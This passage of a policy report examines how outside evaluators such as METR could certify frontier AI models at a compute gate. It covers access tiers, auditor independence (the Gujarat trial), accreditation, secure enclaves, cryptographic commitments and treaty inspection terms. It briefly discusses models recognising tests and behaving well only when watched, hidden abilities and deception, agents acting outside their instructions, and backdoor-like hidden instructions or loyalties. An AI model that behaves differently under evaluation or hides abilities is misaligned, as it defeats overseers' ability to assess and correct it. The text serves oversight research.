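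None of these criticisms stopped Anthropic from training or releasing a model. An evaluator whose refusal could cost a company billions of dollars would face much more pressure, and METR has never been in that position.

### Anthropic's terms of October 2026

On October 15, Anthropic announced closer access for METR. New cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions had come to light every week or two since late August. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), these cases had strengthened calls for independent checks. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the company cannot publish all its safety information, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic instead wants evaluators to see the information and publish reasoned conclusions.

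Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware and office space, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, except about things such as customer data, material covered by lawyer-client privilege and the architecture of its models. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with its competitors and might leak it by accident, and because it usually matters little for assessing risk. When it does matter, staff can share it with internal approval. The contract separates the six from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

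The company sorts its evaluators into three tiers, which the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) sets out in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What it may publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Only what Anthropic selects for a narrowly defined study | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Its findings, without approval. Anthropic can require redactions in certain categories, and the evaluator can say whether it thinks them justified |
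| 3 (METR) | About as much as an employee, including the training process and the safeguards in operation | The same as in tier 2 |

Under these terms, Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's publications, but it makes the final decision on whether information falls into a category it can redact. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Readers would then know that something is wrong, but not how serious it is. This makes the objection useful as a public warning but a poor basis for signing a certificate.

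Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison leaves out that those examiners work for a public authority, and that a bank cannot end their stay because it dislikes their findings. METR's team works under a contract with Anthropic, which points out that it lets evaluators in voluntarily. Anthropic also requires that evaluators not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement, but its operational independence is more debatable, because its six-person team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's hardware.

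Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that a good assessment depends on the evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### A randomised trial of auditors in Gujarat

Companies had some power over METR when it published its work, so its record cannot show what it would have published if they had had none. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat has answered the equivalent question for pollution auditors.

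Gujarat required its more polluting factories to have their emissions audited every year. The auditors needed the state's approval, but each factory chose and paid its own. Between 2009 and 2011, the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the other 240 in the old one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes the results.

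The new system assigned each factory an auditor at random. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the factory could not make payment depend on a favourable report. Independent technical teams back-checked a random 20% of the readings by measuring the same pollutants again. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney gas. Back-checks found that 59% did. Many false readings were just below the limit, where they would satisfy the regulator without looking implausibly clean. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Some auditors worked in both systems at once, and they too reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement did not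 depend on finding more honest people.

The factories then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall relative to the spread of their readings. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear punishment. The experiment changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. Gujarat adopted random assignment for its audits in 2015.

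### From hundreds of factories to a handful of AI companies

The payment rule would be the easiest to copy. Developers applying at a compute gate could pay a fixed charge into a fund, and the authority running the gate could use it to pay the evaluators. The result also counts against any scheme that approves evaluators and then lets companies choose among them, because Gujarat had approved the auditors who falsified readings.

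Random assignment would be harder for AI models than it was in Gujarat, which had hundreds of factories and many auditors who could do roughly the same job. Only about half a dozen companies train the most advanced models, and perhaps two or three organisations can test one thoroughly for a given danger, such as help with biological weapons. Choosing at random from so few evaluators would change little, and after several rounds each evaluator would have worked inside most of the rival companies and learnt their secrets. Even without a lottery, an authority could choose the evaluator, which would remove the company's power to reward leniency.

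Each client also has more power over evaluators because there are so few clients. A Gujarati auditor who lost one factory's business could look for work at hundreds of others, but an AI evaluator who falls out with one developer may lose a large part of the field. A central fund would not solve this alone, because METR relies on developers for access, and a company can withhold access even from an evaluator it doesn't pay. The rules of the gate would also have to require companies to admit whichever evaluator the authority sends.

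Back-checks would need a different design. Suppose an auditor falsifies k readings and a second team repeats a random 20% of all readings. The chance of catching at least one false reading is about

1 − 0.8ᵏ.

If a fifth of an auditor's readings are rechecked at random, the chance of catching at least one false reading is 89% when there are ten, but only 20% when there is one. Pollution auditors take many readings at many sites, so rechecking a small sample deters them from reporting false ones. A compute gate might see a few applications a year, each decided by a few judgements, so a certifier would need to repeat every test that affects the decision.

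Repeating a test is in one respect easier for AI, because a second team can examine exactly the same weights, whereas a factory's emissions vary from day to day. But either team can measure what comes out of a chimney, while a dangerous ability may stay hidden until someone finds the right way to draw it out. A second team can prove that the first missed an ability by finding it, but if neither finds it, both may have used the same inadequate methods. Bonuses for agreement, which worked in Gujarat, might even encourage evaluators to stop searching at the same point. It would be better to pay the second team for finding abilities that the first overlooked.

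### Four levels of assurance

Two audits with the same conclusion can rest on very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would show readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and report mainly on the properties of a particular system. The paper calls this level the peak of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. METR's ten-day assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 seems to fit this level, since it relied mainly on Anthropic's own scores and answers.

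AAL-2 involves more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company, which may arise from its security, its decision-making or models it uses only internally. The paper recommends this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's autumn investigation came closer to AAL-2, but Anthropic still supplied most of the data and could refuse requests.

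At AAL-3, auditors make fewer assumptions and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. Brundage and colleagues think this is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

AAL-4 goes further by letting auditors rule out any deception by the company that matters to the result. It is not yet feasible either, and the paper calls for research and early trials to make both higher levels possible.

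The assurance level that a compute gate needs depends on who has to believe the certificate. A domestic regulator can make up for some missing verification by prosecuting executives who lie to an auditor. A foreign government cannot prosecute them and may suspect that their own government would protect them, so it would want something close to AAL-4. No evaluator can currently provide that level of assurance, which rival states would need for an agreed halt.

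The paper also proposes that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions change, because a change to the model or the software around it can make a finding misleading within days or weeks. For example, a certificate at a compute gate could lapse if the developer found a training method that made the next run much more productive than the evaluators had assumed.

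Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that conduct assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and would benefit from more demand for audits. But they propose rules that would restrict their own employers. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay for their own audits.

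### How accreditation would work, and how it can fail

Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors". Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to inspect and discipline the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The AI body would set standards, subject to the government's final say, and could revoke the accreditation of auditors who fell short. It could also keep up with technical change more easily than a government department.

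The paper suggests tiers of accreditation with endorsements for particular specialities, so that a group might qualify to test a model's hacking ability but not its knowledge of biological weapons. General standards for accreditation already exist. ISO/IEC 17025, for instance, requires testing laboratories to show that they are impartial, employ competent staff, use valid methods and keep adequate records. Accreditors usually read a laboratory's documents, watch its staff at work and return periodically.

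An AI scheme would also have to test how well evaluators elicit a model's abilities. An accreditor could train a model to have a dangerous-looking but harmless ability, hide it behind an unusual instruction, and see whether the evaluator finds it. The accreditor would learn more from this than from reviewing procedures, although an evaluator that finds a planted ability might still miss one that arose on its own.

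An accreditor can suspend an evaluator, narrow the range of tests it may do or withdraw its accreditation. At a compute gate, the accreditor would also have to decide what happens to the certificates the evaluator has already issued, perhaps while a training run that depends on one is under way. The rules could require the developer to pause the run until another evaluator has repeated the evaluation.

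Accreditors find it hardest to withdraw an evaluator's accreditation when there are few evaluators. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002 left four large accounting firms to audit most of the world's biggest companies. In 2005, American prosecutors pursuing one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters settled without a trial, partly because they worried that a conviction could leave only three. If only two organisations could test a frontier model for biological risks, both would know that an accreditor would hesitate to close either one.

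The case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, shows how accreditation can fail even when no one bribes the certifier. In the European Union, medical device makers pay private companies called notified bodies to certify them, and national authorities approve and supervise these companies. PIP chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which certified its quality system from 1997. For years, PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel named in its documents. It knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. TÜV examined the paperwork and the production process but did not test the implants.

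French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received the implants. A French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison. Victims sued TÜV Rheinland. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. A Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021.

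TÜV was competent and experienced, but its approval as a certifier did not make it check what was inside an implant. The EU has since introduced unannounced inspections and sample testing, and experts from the Commission and other member states now help to assess notified bodies. Whoever accredits evaluators for a compute gate would need to make similar demands. An evaluator that only reads a developer's test results may certify a model that differs from the one the company uses. The evaluator should run some of the decisive tests itself, on dates the company does not know, and confirm which model it is testing.

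### Too few people who can do the work

METR's autumn investigation covered one question at one company and took roughly 27 person-weeks, assuming two and a half people worked full-time for eleven weeks. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, spent two months on the chemical and biological sections of Anthropic's February risk report. It read the unredacted text and 110 pages of further material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions. If five developers each applied at a gate twice a year, and each application needed four investigations of METR's size, evaluators would need to do over 20 person-years of specialist work a year, not counting back-checks. That is a small workforce by the standards of aviation or accounting, but its members would need to understand how a frontier model can mislead a tester, and AI companies pay very well for that knowledge.

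Rules that protect independence make the shortage worse. A waiting period for people who leave AI companies would exclude some of the best-qualified candidates while their knowledge is most current. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could form consortia or hire specialist subcontractors. Governments draw on the same small pool. METR works with the UK AI Security Institute and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, so a government that wants a second opinion on METR's work may end up relying on METR's own advice.

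Evaluation is also becoming more difficult. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, judged by how long they take people. By METR's original measure, the time horizon doubled about every four months, an eightfold rise in a year. Evaluators then need tasks that take people eight times as long, and must pay skilled people to attempt them for comparison. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

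Their November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as designing new AI evaluations. Reinforcement learning has improved models most where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A model's choice of research direction is harder to evaluate, because the result may take months to appear and experts may disagree about it. A gate concerned with AI that automates AI research would have to test this kind of judgement.

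The update also suggests that AI cannot yet relieve the shortage of evaluators. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI can save time by running many tests that people have already designed, but for now people still have to decide what to test.

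### What the law requires and what companies want

Laws that require outside audits of AI developers are still rare. Illinois's SB 315 requires them, but California's SB 53 does not. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate those models. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, adds a commitment to use independent external evaluators. The code allows exceptions if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but at a compute gate it would let a company proceed without an outside evaluation because it couldn't find an evaluator.

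The EU's Digital Services Act has more detailed rules on independence. It requires large online platforms to undergo an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor may not sell certain other services to the platform in the year before or after the audit, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years. Its fee cannot depend on the result. The platform still chooses and pays the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system.

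AI companies now support outside evaluation in principle. Several have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Anthropic, includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should admit evaluators as it has. When Amodei proposed this in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. But the industry has no common standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, so each company negotiates its own terms with each evaluator.

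Companies also still pay some of their evaluators. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture and its specialist AI division, Faculty, to test its models and safeguards, and expects each side to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but the people doing this work may depend heavily on the contract. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic would prefer the money to come eventually from government or from a fund with several contributors. Neither source exists yet, so Anthropic pays Accenture directly. It is also discussing trials with METR and other non-profits in which the evaluators would cover their own costs.

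## What must testers see, and can they see it without spreading the weights?

An evaluator with no financial tie to a developer can still pass a dangerous model if its access to the model is too limited. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside evaluators have "black-box" access, which means they can ask a model questions and read its answers but cannot look inside it. Evaluators at a compute gate need more access than that. But people who see more of a model can also copy or misuse more of it, and at an international gate some inspectors would work for rival governments.

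### Seven levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three broad levels. With black-box access, testers can question the model and see its answers, and sometimes its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and permission to fine-tune it (train it further on the tester's own examples). White-box access gives a full view of the internals. A compute gate needs a finer scale that also includes what the tester knows about the developer.

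| Access | Gate question it can answer | Gate question it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public use | Can an ordinary user get dangerous help from the product today? | What could the model do for someone who got round its safeguards? |
| Private interface without safeguards | How much could the model help with a biological weapon or a break-in? | Did it fail because it lacks the ability, or because the tester asked badly? |
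| Raw reasoning text | Did the model refuse, give up or recognise the test? | Does the text show what really produced the answer? |
| Permission to fine-tune | Does a little extra training bring out an ability that questions missed? | Does the model have a hidden behaviour that no test has triggered? |
| Weights | Do the model's internals show signs of hidden abilities or deception? | How did the developer make the model, and what will its methods add next time? |
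| Training records | How much compute did the model take, did it train on the test questions, and how fast are the methods improving? | Are the records complete, and do staff follow the written safeguards? |
| Employee-level access | Would the developer's monitoring catch a misbehaving model in practice? | What has the company hidden from most of its own employees? |

The levels mostly build on one another, although a developer could show its training records to someone who has no access to the model. No level shows what the next model will be able to do, but the last two come closest because they show the methods the developer will use to build it.

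The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that good testing requires at least the second and fourth levels. The institute wants a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, the ability to switch other safeguards on and off, and permission to fine-tune. It also wants regular technical discussions with the developer's own testers. Charnock and colleagues suggest white-box access and comprehensive information when a model is far more capable than its predecessors or when a deployment decision depends on the results. Their suggestion would cover a compute gate, because a sign-off always depends on the results.

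Testers also need time. Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most models, but outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests, but they can rarely design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Longer testing may delay a release, and the developer may change the model during testing. These problems would be smaller at a gate, where the model under test is already finished, though the developer would still be impatient to start its next run.

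### Why questions and answers are not enough

Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer to a question once in 100,000 attempts. A tester who asks 10,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905), yet a product that handles the question millions of times would give the answer repeatedly. With grey-box access, the tester can read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next token and calculate the chance of the whole answer:

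P(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The tester no longer has to wait for the answer to appear, but still has to know which answer to look for.

A reassuring result may also reflect weak elicitation, since better prompts, software tools and fine-tuning can all raise a model's score. In *Early lessons*, written before February 2025, UK AISI admitted it was a long way from being able to claim that its elicitation matched what a determined attacker might achieve. It also thought the science was too young for independent tests to certify that a system was safe. Deeper access improves elicitation. Charnock and colleagues report that researchers who manipulated models' internals found dangerous abilities that question-and-answer tests had missed entirely. Deeper access can also prevent mistaken refusals to certify a model, because testers who can repeat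 a test and know its context are less likely to overestimate the model's abilities.

If a model recognises a test, good behaviour in the test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, raised this concern about the low rates of deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's reasoning text may show that it noticed the test. Its internals may show this even when the text doesn't, though researchers cannot yet reliably detect it there.

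Testers cannot learn other facts from the model's answers, such as whether the developer penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning, or which new training method it plans to use at ten times the scale. A METR employee, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes how hard such facts were to get for METR's pilot with four companies. METR had to show in advance how each question related to misalignment risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The answers then passed through lawyers and communications staff. A friend of the employee compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner about any doors that might be unlocked.

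### What could leak

At two bytes per weight, the 140-billion-weight model from the earlier example takes up about 280 gigabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief who copied it would have the model without paying for its training, and could remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. During a halt, a state or group outside the agreement could get a frontier model this way.

Training methods are even easier to take away, because an inspector can remember them. Leaking them would also do lasting damage to a limit on compute. If methods improve threefold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a secret project that obtained a year's worth of new methods would need only a third of the compute for the same result.

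Even limited access can reveal secrets or enable misuse. Researchers have used the probabilities a model assigns to tokens to work out details of its architecture, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by outside evaluators unlikely, and think that technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably manage the risk. Their view is reasonable for a non-profit under contract to a company, but less so for a foreign inspector whose government would reward stealing secrets.

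Evaluators also have secrets to protect. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders can't fully trust an evaluation if the evaluator lacks privacy. A developer that sees the questions can train its next model on them, perhaps by accident. A government's questions about biological weapons might help someone build such a weapon.

### Supervised testing on the developer's site

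The simplest way to keep the weights from spreading is to have testers work where the weights are stored. The developer would load the model onto machines with no outside connection. The testers would first calculate a hash of the weights, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash of the model the developer actually uses. They would then run their tests under escort, with accounts that expire and logs of every file they open. They would leave with an agreed report but no devices. Bank supervisors and drug inspectors already work under many of these rules.

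*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. The developer controls the machines, so it might swap the model after the fingerprint check or secretly record the test questions, unless the testers can inspect the equipment or bring some of their own. Testers will also remember confidential information they see. Companies in other industries address this problem with "clean teams", people who see confidential material but have no part in competitive decisions. A company can enforce that separation by contract, but it cannot do the same with another country's officials.

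### Secure hardware

Some processors have a sealed area, called a secure enclave or trusted execution environment, which encrypts the data it is working on and keeps out even the machine's owner. The chip can also sign a statement of exactly which software and data it has loaded, using a secret key that nobody can extract, a process called attestation. Two parties who distrust each other could use such a chip to test one party's model with questions that only the other knows.

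Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype. It works in four steps:

1. The enclave starts up from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement confirming this, which both sides check.
2. The developer encrypts its weights for the enclave and uploads them. The auditor does the same with its test code and questions.
3. The enclave calculates the fingerprints of the model and the tests, runs the tests and releases one overall result.
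4. The chip signs a record that ties the result to both fingerprints, and the enclave publishes the record in a public log.

Anyone who later uses the model through a similar enclave can check that its fingerprint matches that of the model the auditor tested. At a compute gate, this would stop a developer from submitting one model for certification while using a stronger one.

The prototype ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, on ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips that normally run AI. Using ordinary processors made each token about 22 times as expensive, and the enclave roughly doubled the cost again, bringing it to $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip. The prototype produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip, so a test that needs ten million tokens would take 63 days on one machine instead of 14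 hours. Schnabl and colleagues think a version on suitable graphics chips could cut the overhead to about five times.

They also had to compress the model to make it fit, which partly explains why its score on a general knowledge test fell from 58.9% to 51.4%. This would matter at a gate because a compressed copy may lack an ability that the full model has, and so could pass when the full model would fail.

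In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test of one of its commercial models inside enclaves on graphics chips. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the two evaluators were the auditing institute AVERI, which used unreleased questions from the benchmark group MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which used its own. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software that handled each side's approvals.

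The Google pilot was a large advance on the 2024 trial that Falcon, Wagh and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. In that trial, staff from Anthropic and the UK institute tested only GPT-2, an old public model, with public data. But the Google pilot used a small, cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the evaluators ran sets of prompts prepared in advance. At a gate, the same protection would have to work for the largest models, which run on many chips at once, and for tests in which the model works for hours with software tools.

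Google also owned the model and the cloud that ran it. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to stop even an attacker with physical access to the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) offers less assurance, because chip makers have tended to sacrifice resistance to physical attack for speed, leaving users dependent on the cloud company to guard the hardware. The evaluators in Google's pilot therefore had to trust Google not to tamper with its own machines. That seems safe to assume of Google when only a few benchmark questions are at stake, but not of two governments facing a decision worth billions of dollars.

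Either government might also suspect a foreign chipmaker of building in a secret way to read the data or forge the signature. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' chips, so that each side can rely on the result it trusts. This makes the result harder to forge, but it also increases the risk of theft, since one faulty enclave is enough to leak the weights.

Secure hardware also limits what a tester can discover. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can safely accept secret tests if the only output is "pass" or "fail", because so little information can escape. But a human tester who finds something odd wants to see it and design a new test, and every intermediate result that helps the tester do so also reveals some of the developer's secrets.

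### Cryptographic proofs about a computation

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust a chip. On the day it finishes a model, a developer can publish a fingerprint of the weights, training data and code. This fingerprint, called a cryptographic commitment, reveals nothing useful about them, but it will not match if the developer later hands over a different file.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes a testing system based on these commitments. The states would jointly build and guard a neutral data centre. The developer's data centre would produce commitments as it worked, and the developer would later send the real data, encrypted, to the neutral site. Computers there would check the data against the commitments and run the other state's secret tests. Only the results would leave the site. The commitments could come from secure features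 of the AI chips or from separate devices that record all traffic on the data centre's network. These devices could be much simpler than AI chips, and so easier for both sides to inspect.

The report concludes that states could not yet verify rules about what happens inside data centres, but probably could after five years of serious effort. A halt that began before then would have to rely on human inspectors at first.

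*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, tries to shorten the wait by using existing equipment. It assumes the worst case, in which each government conspires with all its companies, one side to cheat and the other to steal. Network devices would record commitments to everything the developer's chips did. The inspecting state would then pick some records at random, and the developer would have to load the original data into computers in a sealed room with no outside connection. These computers would repeat the calculation and release only an answer in an agreed form. Several simple machines from different suppliers would check each other, so neither side would have to trust the other's chips.

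Random checks can deter cheating without catching every case. A state that wants to stay undetected has no reason to cheat if

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain.

This suits the long period between gates, when a developer might run thousands of forbidden calculations and detecting just one would expose it. It is less useful for the gate test, which happens once. Cankaya also warns that a mismatch could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate mismatches, because treating every one as a violation would soon end the agreement, while excusing every one would let cheats blame faults.

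Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a replacement for the sealed room if the technique matures. The developer would publish a proof that a model it had committed to produced a certain answer, and others could check the proof without seeing the weights. For large models this still takes far too much computation, and Schnabl and colleagues describe it as orders of magnitude slower than their own method. Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer ran the test correctly on the right model, so a dangerous ability could still go undetected if the test failed to draw it out.

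### AI reviewers whose memory is erased

Baker and colleagues compare three ways of examining confidential material. A fixed program protects secrets well but detects only what its designers anticipated. A human auditor can investigate surprises but will remember what they found. An AI auditor might combine the advantages of both. It could read all the training records inside a sealed cluster and devise new tests as it went. It would then release a short verdict, and the operators would wipe its memory.

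A developer could check that a reviewer's computer had kept nothing by making it fill its memory with new data. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports experiments with this method as a way to check whether a data centre is hiding data or programs. The checker sends the machine a starting number, from which it must calculate enough new numbers to fill all its memory. The checker then asks for the numbers at random locations, with a deadline of about a thousandth of a second. A machine that had kept other data would not have room for all the numbers, and would have to recalculate the missing ones in that time. The processor in the experiment could do 40.9 million steps a second, or 40,900 before the deadline, so samdorey made recalculating a missing number take at least 65,536 steps.

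From these tests, samdorey estimates that wiping the working memory of one unit of Nvidia's GB200 system would take 43 minutes. Wiping its disks as well could take over 24 hours, because disks slow down sharply when they write continuously. A reviewer's computer would therefore be better off without disks. Just under a gigabyte might remain unwiped. That is far too small to hold a frontier model's weights, but it could hold hundreds of thousands of pages of text, which is much more than a training method takes up.

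Both sides would also have to trust the AI reviewer's judgement. If one side had trained it, the other might suspect a hidden instruction to approve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes AI reviewers as promising but under-explored, and as dependent on favourable progress in AI's abilities and safety.

Baker and colleagues were unsure when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough to act as auditors. METR's November update gives little reason to let agents make gate decisions yet. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

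An AI reviewer might do much better at narrow tasks, such as checking that training records match a declared amount of compute. But whether a developer's evidence justifies a larger run is a judgement on which even experts disagree, as Anthropic and METR did over the warning threshold. For now, AI reviewers could search confidential records on behalf of human inspectors, who would still need to see enough to judge the results.

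### The access terms in MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on people at the site. Under Article IV, before a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state must give the treaty's technical body all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. The body's staff may examine these at the training facility or through secure systems that the body has approved. The state supervises and logs their access to the data and protects the data against copying. If the state does not show them enough, the body may refuse the run.

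American and Chinese inspectors must be physically present, and the run also needs their approval. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, and they may not take away any storage devices or data. Once training begins, the body can monitor it and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities or behaviour. The state must also give the body the finished model and, on request, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

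These terms give access to most of the training records and eventually to the weights, so they go much further than any outside evaluator's current contract. But the draft bans inspectors from removing data, which is hard to reconcile with letting the technical body request checkpoints containing the complete weights. The draft requires the body to have robust security and leaves the details of monitoring to an annex. If the body kept the checkpoints at its own headquarters, it would gradually collect the weights of every monitored model in the world, and intelligence services would want to steal them.

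The danger is tolerable in MIRI's plan because the models are fairly weak by design. The list of approved techniques helps too, since inspectors would mostly see methods that the technical body already knew. Neither protection would be as strong at a gate between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, where a stolen checkpoint could be among the most capable models in existence. At such a gate, inspectors should test checkpoints at the site where the developer made them, and the technical body should keep only the fingerprints.

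### From publishing all research to ending it

In *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposes that the United States and China regulate frontier AI together. Each government would need to see how the other used its chips. The group compares four ways of arranging this and gives a very rough estimate of how much of the developers' algorithmic knowledge would leak under each.

| Option | Who sees the research | New training runs | Expected leak |
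| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total research transparency | Everyone sees almost all algorithms, code and experiments. Weights and some data stay secret | Yes | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors from both countries inside a guarded site. Outsiders read reports that both sides have approved | Yes | 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who stay on site and cannot send information out | Yes | 14% |
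| Shut it all down | Nobody, because large-scale AI research ends. Inspectors check only declared chips and sites | No | Not applicable |

The AI Futures Project prefers the first option. Today, a government that wants advice on a confidential safety question can often consult only experts who work for the companies it regulates. If the research were public, academics and rival companies could look for mistakes in a developer's safety argument. Companies would also have less reason to race for better algorithms, because competitors would get them immediately. Training a secret loyalty into a model would be much harder if everyone could inspect the training process.

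Under total transparency, members of the public could pay to run experiments inside the research data centres without the weights being published. A limit of about one megabyte a second on all outgoing data would make it harder to smuggle a model out, but someone using the whole channel could send out the example's 280-gigabyte model in just over three days. Protection therefore also depends on the plan's other rules, which make users bid against each other for outgoing capacity and put everything they send on a public record. Someone might still hide pieces of a model in data that looks harmless.

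The main objection is that openness would help projects that ignore the agreement. A state with hidden chips could read the best methods as soon as researchers discovered them. The AI Futures Project accepts this risk because it fears bad regulation more than secret projects, and it would have the two governments slow the discovery of new algorithms. Whether the risk is worth taking depends largely on how well inspectors can find chips. Published methods might not bring a secret project with little compute near the frontier, but they might allow one with a large hidden data centre to catch up.

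Openness could also discourage useful safety research. A company that had to publish every embarrassing result might stop looking for such results, but it would have less to fear from showing them only to auditors. The METR employee on Planned Obsolescence would welcome total transparency but calls it a very tall order, because the most powerful companies in the world would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The employee expects a more limited system based on outside auditors.

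Filtered transparency is the closest of the four to such a system, and it could serve a compute gate without requiring companies to publish their methods. Auditors from both countries would work beside the researchers and see the same evidence. But fewer people would check each safety argument, and researchers could still take what they know home. The AI Futures Project expects algorithms to leak mainly this way, since searching researchers for drives doesn't stop them from remembering ideas. Its third option would prevent this by keeping researchers and auditors inside, but officials in Washington and Beijing would then have little means of checking the auditors' conclusions.

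## Can national institutes test well and judge their own country's companies fairly?

If two governments agreed to a halt, someone would have to certify the evidence on behalf of each, whether it came from auditors inside a guarded data centre or from secure chips. A state can force a company to give evaluators access and punish it for lying, which METR cannot do. But the state may want the company to pass, because the company brings in taxes, prestige and military power.

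### Four bodies that could sign today

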